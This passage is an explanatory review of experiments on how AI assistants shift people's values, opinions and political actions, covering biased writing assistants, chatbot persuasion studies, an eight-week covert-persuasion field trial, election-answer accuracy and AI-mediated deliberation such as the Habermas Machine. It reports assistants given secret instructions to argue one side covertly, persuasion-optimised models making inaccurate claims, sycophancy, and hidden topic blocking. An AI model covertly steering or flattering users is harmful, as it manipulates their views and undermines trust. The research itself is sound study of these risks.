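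Only the second dilemma involved AI, and 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the assistants to help people think without making recommendations or arguing for any value. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written summary of the considerations already in the dilemma.

The main measure was how much more weight people gave to personal values (such as independence, new experiences, success and status) than to social ones (such as tradition, security and care for others). Rahman and colleagues first subtracted each person's average rating, so that the measure reflected priorities and not how generously people rated everything. On a six-point scale, people who had talked to an assistant moved towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points more (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) than those who had only read the summary. After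 the third dilemma, a few minutes later and without AI, the difference was close to zero. Most of the shift came from higher ratings for success and status, while ratings for care for others hardly changed.

All three assistants moved people in the same direction. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models may share an individualist outlook from Western training data, but the experiment does not establish this. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than reading the summary, so extra time spent thinking about the dilemma could have caused the shift. The researchers did not record which side people's advice favoured, so it is unclear whether the shift changed what anyone recommended.

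### Why some shifts lasted

| Experiment | What the AI was to do | What people judged at the end | Effect straight after | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues, 53 people | Move the rating in a set direction | The acts they had discussed | 0.5 points more lenient, 1.25 points stricter (nine-point scale) | 0.7 and 1.5 points after two weeks |
| Lyu and colleagues, 124 people | Argue from duty or from consequences | The dilemmas they had discussed | 0.90 and 0.98 standard deviations | 0.53 and 0.73 after two weeks |
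| Rahman and colleagues, 200 people | Help people think, without advising | Their own values, after a new dilemma | 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations | About zero within minutes |

The time between measurements cannot explain the disagreement by itself, because the shift that disappeared was remeasured after the shortest interval. Deliberate steering probably explains part of it. A chatbot that steers people towards a conclusion gives them arguments for it, and they may remember a good argument two weeks later, whereas an assistant that only makes some considerations more prominent gives them less to remember.

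The measures also differ. In the two experiments with lasting effects, people judged the same cases they had discussed. They could have remembered an argument about that manager, or just their last answer, without changing how they would judge a different manager. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new descriptions each time, which is a stricter test of whether a change lasts. The new dilemma may also have brought other values to mind. The policy questions in the second experiment by Lyu and colleagues were about new cases, but people answered them in the same session. None of the three experiments steered people and then tested them on new cases weeks later.

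Lasting changes in general values are possible. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which a 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others still had a detectable effect after four weeks. Even a brief shift could affect a planning comment that a resident submits right after talking to an assistant. It is unknown whether brief shifts add up over years of use, perhaps into something like value capture.

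### Writing with a biased assistant

People who ask an assistant to help them write may not think of it as giving moral or political advice. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) began the research on how such help influences people's views with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. They could accept its suggestions word by word. The researchers gave the assistant hidden instructions to argue for one side, and repeated them throughout the text because the model otherwise tended to follow the writer's own opinion.

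Independent judges found that the posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and the writers' answers in a later survey leaned the same way. Jakesch and colleagues call this latent persuasion, in which a model influences people by making some views easier to express than others. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that most participants did not notice the bias and that a repeat of the experiment on another topic had a similar result.

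In 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech led a larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In two experiments with 2,582 people, writers' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions had more effect than ready-made arguments, so writing with them seems to matter.

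Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how this happens. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant, replaying each session to prompt their memories. Writers usually started with their own ideas, such as friends they had made online. When they paused to think, a suggestion appeared and they read it. One said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing". They began to consider whether they agreed with the suggestion rather than what they thought about the subject.

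Many writers readily agreed with suggested sentences that they would not have thought of, because the sentences were well written or did not contradict anything they meant to say. They then added examples from their own lives, which made the assistant's idea feel like theirs. Even a rejected suggestion could set the subject, for example when a writer argued against it. Writers still felt in control because they could edit or delete anything, though they could not choose which ideas the assistant offered.

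Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, probably because they spent time reading suggestions. The odds that they wrote about a topic were about four times as high if they saw at least one suggestion on it, which would raise a 10% chance to about 31%. When only the text they composed themselves was counted, the odds were 1.65 times as high.

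These odds probably overstate the assistant's influence. Its suggestions continued what people had already written, so someone who was going to discuss loneliness anyway would have seen more suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between assistants is more reliable, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people with the favourable one wrote more about staying connected.

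Bhat and colleagues think writers may persuade themselves as they elaborate on a suggestion, since people tend to find arguments more convincing when they have helped make them, but their study did not test this. The study also used an old, deliberately biased model whose suggestions frequently interrupted writers, so a resident who asks a chatbot for a full draft may not have the same experience.

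### What readers infer about the writer

AI writing help can also mislead readers. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults for their views on political proposals. Each person rated their agreement, listed reasons and wrote a paragraph. An AI model (ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek) then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the person's own paragraph, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and they preferred the AI's version to their own 63% of the time. In about half of those cases, they said it expressed their opinion better.

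Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. On 100-point scales, they rated the same writers 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme with AI than in their own words, and rated the paragraphs 23.4 points more informative. They also guessed that the writers were better educated and richer when AI was used. The AI changed readers' impressions less when it had more of the writer's own material. The average change was 10.5 points when it had only the score and 4.8 when it rewrote the writer's paragraph.

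Röttger and colleagues call these changes distortions, but they measured them against how readers saw the writer's own paragraph. Someone who writes badly may be more confident, or hold a stronger opinion, than their paragraph suggests. Still, most writers said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme, and they seldom edited the paragraphs that had this effect. A planning officer reading such comments could conclude that residents are more divided over the wood than they really are.

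Readers also trusted AI-assisted writers more. In a game where readers could send part of 20p to a paragraph's author, they sent 1.56p more when AI had written the paragraph. AI paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale. Both effects were larger where the AI had changed readers' impressions most. But these changes were largest when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so part of the advantage may come from comparing AI text with poor writing.

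Attempts to reduce the distortion had mixed results. Warning people that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme did not reliably change how often they edited the text or preferred it. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's position reduced the exaggeration only from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. The exaggeration fell to 3.4 points when the researchers trained models to predict how extreme a paragraph would seem, had the AI write several versions, and chose the one whose predicted score was closest to that of the writer's own paragraph.

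But writers liked these paragraphs less, and the share who preferred the AI's version fell from 59% to 49%. The method also made them seem less clear and confident, which were qualities they wanted. A developer who trains an assistant on user approval therefore has little incentive to use this method.

People may rely less on an AI when writing if they first see information about its values. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 149 Indian and American participants, some of whom saw a chart of an AI's supposed values. On average, this reduced the share of text they took from the AI by about 20%. The participants wrote about subjects such as their favourite food, and the study did not test whether the chart protected their opinions.

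### Reflection or suggestion

A resident might come to care more about habitat because an assistant raised a consideration that they examined and accepted, or because the assistant kept bringing habitat up. Both processes can lead to the same rating, as Elster's argument about sour grapes implies, so comparing ratings before and after does not show which one occurred.

A lasting change in view does not show that people examined the arguments either. Lyu and colleagues take the effect after two weeks as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. The effect is some evidence that participants were not just being agreeable, but people can also hold on to an idea they never examined. The style of a conversation can be misleading too. The chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment asked open questions and restated people's reasons, as a good teacher might, but the researchers had fixed its direction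 by a rule before anyone gave a reason.

A better test is to see how people respond to further reasons and information. If they changed their minds through reflection, strong arguments should have moved them more than weak ones. They should also be able to keep the new view after learning how the assistant steered them and what it left out. None of these experiments compared strong and weak arguments, or presented the missing side and then asked participants again. Rahman and colleagues told participants at the end that the study was about changes in values, but did not repeat the questionnaire.

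The follow-up on biased writing assistants came closest to such a test. Some participants learned about the bias only after they finished writing, and Digital Watch reports that this did not prevent the shift in their attitudes. They may have reconsidered their new opinions and still agreed with them, or they may have been unable to tell how much the suggestions had influenced them.

The replays Bhat and colleagues used let writers see the influence for themselves. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment. After watching the replay, the participant recognised that the suggestions had leaned towards those subjects but defended accepting them because they "weren't wrong". Each suggestion may well have been right, but agreeing with them one at a time is different from weighing them against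 the benefits the participant had meant to write about.

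## Experiments on political persuasion by chatbots

Most of the evidence on whether chatbots can change political opinions, as they changed moral judgements in Hong Kong, comes from survey experiments. Researchers recruit people online, ask for their opinion on an issue, randomly assign some to talk to a chatbot that argues for one side, and then ask again. These experiments measure the effect of a persuasive conversation but not how often people would have one if nobody arranged it, which turns out to matter a great deal.

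### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. On average, a conversation moved opinions 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

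The researchers then looked for ways to increase this effect. In the most successful kind of training, they used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. The second model works much like a preference model, which predicts approval instead. Training for persuasion raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. One small, freely available model went from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained less from the method, about 0.6 points on average.

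Instructions also affected how persuasive a model was. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by 8.3 points, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, 27% more. Telling a model to frame its case in terms of the listener's own moral values worked less well than telling it only to be persuasive.

Personalisation had a much smaller effect than many people fear. In the British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving the models information about each participant, such as their existing opinion, age and party, added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. It found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found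 conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. The British result carries more weight because that study was larger.

The more persuasive methods also made the models less accurate. Across all conversations, fact-checkers and an AI system rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. When the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out disagreeing. A model using that combination would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which six or seven would be inaccurate.

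The false claims don't seem to explain why the chatbots persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior member of the team, suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

Persuasion through facts is less troubling than persuasion through flattery, because changing one's mind in response to evidence is part of good deliberation. But nobody can check 22 claims in nine minutes, and even checking them all would not be enough. As Rand says, "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

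### Voters and candidates

Hause Lin and colleagues, including Rand, tested chatbots that campaigned for candidates in three national elections. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the study, says 2,306 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election and knew the AI would try to persuade them. The chatbot argued politely for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

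Waldron reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the measured effect of campaign advertising in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate by about 10 points. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because Americans had already heard most of the arguments about Trump and Harris, but the experiments did not test this explanation.

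Chatbots that could not use facts were much less persuasive. In all three countries, chatbots campaigning for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts.

Part of the effect lasted at least a month. About a third of the American effect remained then, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study. In the British experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

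Chatbots that argued for the candidate a participant already preferred strengthened that preference only slightly. This result is relevant to sycophancy, since a sycophantic assistant is more likely to confirm its user's politics than to challenge them. However, one short conversation is a weak test of sycophancy's effects, and the experiment could not measure what a year of agreement would do. Participants who already supported a candidate also had less room to increase their support.

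### From opinions to signatures

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to act, which takes more effort than stating an opinion in a questionnaire. They recruited 14,779 adults in the UK and assigned each one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Some participants talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to sign, and others talked to one about a neutral topic. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

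The persuasive chatbot raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, which used a new sample and new strategies. It also increased how much people in the first experiment gave to the organisation, but only by about 8p each.

The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. These correlations compare experimental conditions, so they do not mean that individuals signed regardless of what they believed. They are also imprecise, because with only 15 conditions, a true correlation of about 0.5 could easily produce a result near zero.

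Other results also support the distinction between opinions and actions. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting petition signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The most successful strategy for getting signatures raised signing by 23.7 points. It let the chatbot combine several techniques, such as stirring emotions, helping people plan when to act and asking them to imagine regretting inaction. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who did.

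Much of this effect is therefore mobilisation, which parties and charities have always attempted. Someone who signs a petition they already agree with has not adopted someone else's value. But a council that receives a thousand such signatures may misjudge how strongly residents feel, and planning officers may make the same mistake when AI rewrites residents' comments.

Participants in all these studies had agreed to take a paid survey that included the conversation. Both Hackenburg papers warn that it may be hard to get people to engage for as long without payment.

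### Eight weeks of covert argument

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed at once. A company that wanted to steer its users more discreetly could have its chatbot raise a subject only when it seemed relevant, and do so for months.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried exactly this. They built their own assistant, with web search, voice and the other features of a commercial product, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants used it for four weeks so that they would get to know it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks:

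- For 1,422 people, the assistant had a secret instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone.
- For 1,106 people, the assistant had no such instruction.
- Another 632 people also used the unmodified assistant, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money and AI. The secret instruction told the assistant to wait for such a conversation and then add one or two sentences for or against the policy, at most once per conversation. Participants received $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

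At the end of the experiment, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income. Eight weeks of covert argument had moved opinions in the intended direction by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the policy, the covert argument would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

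The assistant had trouble finding opportunities to mention basic income. After five weeks, it had done so with only a third of the people it was supposed to influence. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. By the end, the assistant had mentioned the policy to 60% of the group, in about 3.4% of their conversations.

### How far exposure explains the result

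Lack of exposure explains much of the small effect, but not all of it. The secret instruction raised by about 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. If these people had moved as much as people did in the open conversation, the average shift for the whole group would have been about 0.18 standard deviations (0.51 × 0.36). The actual average was 0.034, which implies that these people moved by only about 0.068.

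Roughly a factor of two in the tenfold gap comes from people who never heard the argument, and a factor of five from its weaker effect on those who did. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those whose conversations offered few, but they were no more persuaded.

The covert arguments were weak partly because they were short. The sentences that named basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. An aside about basic income in an answer about rent is also easier to ignore than a conversation about basic income. Low exposure therefore explains more of the gap when it includes how little of the argument people saw, as well as how seldom they saw it.

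Timing probably matters too, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas people might have read the covert arguments weeks earlier. If the open conversation's effect had faded as GPT-4o's did in the British experiments, it would have been about 0.14 after a month, four times the covert effect instead of ten. The experiment can't confirm this because Velez and colleagues cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later when the first effect proved so small.

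An earlier side experiment on the same platform helps to separate the effects of secrecy and exposure. In July, the researchers assigned 4,423 people to an assistant that either argued that social media benefits mental health or gave a balanced account, then paid them to discuss social media with it. The assistant kept its instructions secret, but this time it did not have to wait for a relevant topic to come up.

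| What the assistant did | How the topic arose | Effect at the first measurement | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued covertly about basic income for eight weeks | Only when a conversation offered an opening | 0.034 standard deviations | Not measured |
| Argued covertly that social media is beneficial | Researchers paid people to discuss it | 0.17 | 0.10 after three weeks, 0.03 after nine |
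| Argued openly about basic income once | Researchers arranged the conversation | 0.36 | Not measured |

The effect on views of social media was still detectable after three weeks, but by nine weeks it was too small to distinguish from zero. It appeared mainly in answers to questions about harm. For example, people became less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, and this change was still detectable in most of the later surveys. Support for banning children under 16 from social media did not reliably change. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance, and the topics differed, so the comparison with basic income is rough. Still, it suggests covert persuasion can work when people are already discussing the subject.

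### What the field experiment leaves open

A resident who asks an assistant about the wood has raised the issue themselves, so the assistant can discuss the developer's plans at length without looking suspicious. The lack of openings to discuss politics protected people in the field experiment, but it would not protect this resident. Velez and colleagues agree that a chatbot has the most opportunity to persuade when users bring up politics, but note that such users tend to be politically engaged and hard to persuade. They are probably hard to persuade about presidential candidates, but this is less clear for a local drainage scheme on which even a keen voter has no settled view.

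An assistant would have more chances to persuade people over a longer period. At the original pace, it would have needed another 11 weeks to reach 60% of the group. But seven weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing, and people who heard more arguments did not shift their views more. This is some evidence against a steady build-up, though eight weeks is too short to establish what happens over several years.

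A company could also make its assistant lean in one political direction on many topics at once. Each answer might have little effect, but the bias could appear in far more conversations. Velez and colleagues think outside auditors would find such a bias more easily, because they could ask the assistant the same questions repeatedly and compare its answers over time. The bias would be harder to find if it had been there from the start, since auditors would have no answers from before the bias to compare against.

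Small shifts can decide close votes. If 50.5% of voters favour a proposal, it fails if one voter in a hundred switches from supporting to opposing it. A covert campaign that used an AI assistant to shift its users' support by 1 percentage point would need nearly every voter to use that assistant to achieve this. If a fifth of voters used it, the overall shift would be about 0.2 points, which could still matter in the closest contests.

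Companies also have a commercial reason not to attempt covert persuasion. People in the covert group rated the assistant slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they used it just as much during the study. In a separate test, a preference model scored the covert replies higher than replies to the same messages from an assistant told to persuade openly. Training on approval may therefore discourage an assistant from lecturing users on subjects they did not raise, but it can also make the assistant agree with opinions users bring up themselves.

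The study may understate what a determined company could do. The researchers used only a written instruction, without the persuasion training that worked in the British experiments, and participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. But other features, such as the choice of topic and the payments for regular use, probably made persuasion easier than usual.

### How often voters ask chatbots for help

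Political conversations make up a small share of AI assistant use. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. On the researchers' own platform, 0.74% of conversations concerned the midterm elections.

Surveys of people give much higher figures. In AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 21% of US adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. In a National Conference on Citizenship survey cited in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information.

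The two kinds of figure are compatible because one counts conversations and the other counts people. If someone talks to an assistant ten times a week and asks about the election once in 20 weeks, the election accounts for 0.5% of their conversations. That conversation may come just before they fill in a ballot. A low share of conversations about elections is therefore good evidence that a covert campaign would struggle to find openings, but it does not establish that chatbots have little part in voters' decisions.

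Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* finds that Americans mostly ask Claude for political information, not recommendations, and ask for more of it near elections. Claude still chooses which facts to include in its answers, and facts were what made chatbots persuasive in the survey experiments.

### The accuracy of election answers

An assistant can mislead a voter without having a political aim. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR, the American public radio network, that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) describes part of the evidence, a test of seven AI services for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The testers used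 the exact wording of common Google searches as questions.

In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained inaccurate or outdated information. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline, try to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers contained inaccurate or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic told NPR that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web.

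The services refused, failed or gave no answer on 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Other tests give different error rates, largely because their tasks differ. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, found problems in 29% of answers to general questions in English, but more than half of the problem answers were incomplete or unclear rather than wrong. ISD judged that 12% could seriously mislead a voter. Schaul and Duncan of the *Washington Post* set a harder task, asking six chatbots for voter guides to addresses in every US county. Some of the more than 3,000 guides they analysed listed races that did not exist.

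Two models have improved on simple facts. CyberScoop describes repeat tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in which their error rates fell to zero in 2026. Yet when the testers asked ChatGPT for the current candidates in primaries for governor, its list was incomplete 88.9% of the time. Voters can't weigh up a candidate who is missing from the list, and may have no reason to suspect the omission. Yamil Velez, who led the field experiment, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that current tools probably favour the more vocal candidates.

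Official data can fix some of these errors. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now uses deadlines and voting locations that Democracy Works compiles with election officials. No official source can supply a neutral summary of why someone should prefer one candidate, so that part of the answer still depends on what the assistant selects.

These tests measured the answers, not what voters came to believe. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* studied voters and found that around one in eight used chatbots for information at the time of the 2024 general election, with little evidence that this made them less informed. Velez also told the *Inquirer* that few voters will spend hours researching their choices at the county clerk's office. Such a voter may still learn more from a chatbot that leaves out a candidate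 than they would have found out otherwise.

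## Trials of AI inside citizen deliberation

A chatbot that informs one voter at a time leaves out the discussion between citizens that is part of deliberation, and that discussion is hard to offer to many people. Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people hear evidence, discuss an issue and make recommendations, typically have 50 to 200 members (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026, *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*). Public hearings are open to more people but favour those with free time and confidence. Language models can summarise thousands of comments, translate between participants and help people put their views into words, and each extra participant adds little to the cost. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, thinks this could extend structured dialogue from dozens of people to tens of thousands,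 but that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern it.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Much of the recent work in this field starts from a system built at Google DeepMind and named after Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, designed it to act like a mediator who hears from each person privately and then proposes a statement the whole group might accept. Groups usually had five members and spent about 15 minutes on each question:

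1. Each participant writes a short opinion alone.
2. A language model drafts many candidate group statements that combine the opinions.
3. A second model, called a reward model, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as if they were ballots and selects the statements that do best.
5. Participants rank the selected statements themselves, and their real rankings decide the winner.
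6. Each participant privately criticises the winner. The system drafts and selects revised statements, and participants rank those too.
7. Participants choose between the winning original and the winning revision.

The method of counting favours compromises. Suppose five residents rank three candidate statements about the wood, which support building on the whole site, building only along the edge, or building nothing. Two residents prefer the whole site, then the edge, then nothing. Two others have the opposite order. The fifth prefers the edge, then the whole site, then nothing. The edge statement wins because it beats each of the others by three votes to two when they are compared in pairs, even though only one resident put it first.

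### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 people in the UK. In one experiment, they formed 75 groups of six and gave one member of each group the role of mediator, along with some training and a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. The other members preferred the AI's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. These mediators were not professionals, and this comparison left out the stage at which participants criticise a draft. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings showed no reliable difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

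Criticism improved the statements. In the three main groups of participants, people preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. They might have liked it only because it came later and they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some revisions ignored the criticisms. Participants ranked the revisions that used the criticisms above those that ignored them.

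People's views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other, and it rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five with nobody neutral, one person switching to the majority raises this measure by 40 points, so the average change is equivalent to one person switching in every five discussions. Agreement did not rise among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, but they did not talk to one another either, so the result does not show that the AI does better than a conversation. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that mediation itself may matter more than whether a human or an AI does it.

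Minorities kept some influence over the text. They made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms. People's own positions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. The assembly discussed nine issues over three one-hour sessions, without the expert testimony that real assemblies usually hear. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. No public decision depended on the assembly.

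### Optimising for endorsement

The Habermas Machine is a clear example of AI optimisation in the engineering sense. Its reward model works much like the preference model behind a chatbot, except that it makes a separate prediction for each person. The optimisation also accounts for much of the system's success. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

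Sycophancy is harder here than in a private chat, because a sentence that flatters one participant may lose the support of another. Vagueness, however, can please everyone. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that in very large groups, optimising for endorsement might produce short, bland statements that say little. They suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in stages. Residents could inspect the statement at every stage, and a concern that matters at a few tables would at least appear in those tables' statements. (The models of local and global AIs give a related reason for not averaging everyone at once.)

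The system produces a proposal and does not optimise in the political sense of computing what a council should do. Participants have real power to criticise and vote on the proposal, as the extra weight for minorities shows, but they vote only on candidates that the reward model has already selected. One candidate wins even if participants give all of them low marks. Participants also had no say over the questions, which the researchers generated with a language model and then vetted to avoid offensive commentary.

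The reward model's predictions should also be checked, since they may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose showing participants what the system predicts about them so that they can correct mistakes. This would help honest participants, but others might learn from it how to misstate their opinions to shift the group statement in their favor.

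### Other jobs for the machine

Participants in Polis, a platform for large consultations, submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's, but they cannot reply to one another. The software writes no statements itself. It groups people who vote alike and highlights statements with support in every group. It can score a statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees. Suppose one group has 800 members and another has 200. A statement supported by 90% of the large group and 10% of the small one has 74% support overall but scores only 0.09. A statement supported by 60% of each group scores 0.36 and ranks higher. This scoring keeps the large group from outvoting the small one, but choosing it is also a political decision about what counts as agreement.

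In Taiwan, a public process called vTaiwan used Polis in 2015 to discuss how to regulate Uber. Officials, taxi firms and Uber then discussed the widely supported statements in a broadcast meeting, and the government later wrote new rules for app-based taxis. Polis grouped the opinions, while people wrote the statements, negotiated and made the decisions. Its code is open source, so outsiders can check the grouping.

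Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis in early 2025 to ask residents what they wanted for the area over the next 25 years. About 8,000 people took part and cast more than a million votes. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used language models to sort the ideas into topics and summarise them. This is harder to check than a vote count, but residents could compare the summary with the statements and votes behind it. The results informed the area's long-term plan but did not bind officials, so residents had more say over the agenda than over any particular decision.

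AI also collected voters' views before this year's lower house election in Japan. Wichers's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* describes how a new party, Team Mirai, used a chatbot to explain its proposals, answer more than 38,000 questions and gather over 6,000 suggestions. The party chose to represent voters who doubted the other parties' promises to cut consumption tax, and it won 11 seats. Politicians decided what to do with the suggestions, and voters could judge the result. But the party published part of the chatbot's code, which revealed a list of blocked terms that limited its responses on some issues. Voters using the chatbot could not have known which subjects it would avoid.

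Other trials put AI inside the conversation itself:

- **Rewording.** Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The person could accept, change or ignore each suggestion. Their partner rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed position on the policy.
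- **Adding arguments.** In the two randomised experiments in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot looked for arguments that a chatroom had missed and introduced them. The range of arguments grew, whether or not participants knew that the bot was an AI.
- **Moderating.** Tessler, Evans and colleagues cite a study of Stanford University's deliberation platform in which participants rated AI-moderated discussions about as highly as human-moderated ones, including on whether the group considered opposing arguments.

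None of these three trials led to a public decision. They also differ in who can catch a mistake. A writer can reject a bad rewording before anyone else sees it, but other participants will not notice when a moderator wrongly removes a comment. Someone who needs a translation usually can't tell whether it is accurate. Reber therefore proposes checks for each task, such as whether a moderator is stricter with some ideas, whether a summary gives some groups less space, and whether a translator does worse in some languages. Such checks are needed, since Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that AI summaries underrepresent minority views and change with the order in which the model receives the comments.

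### Whether agreement is the right target

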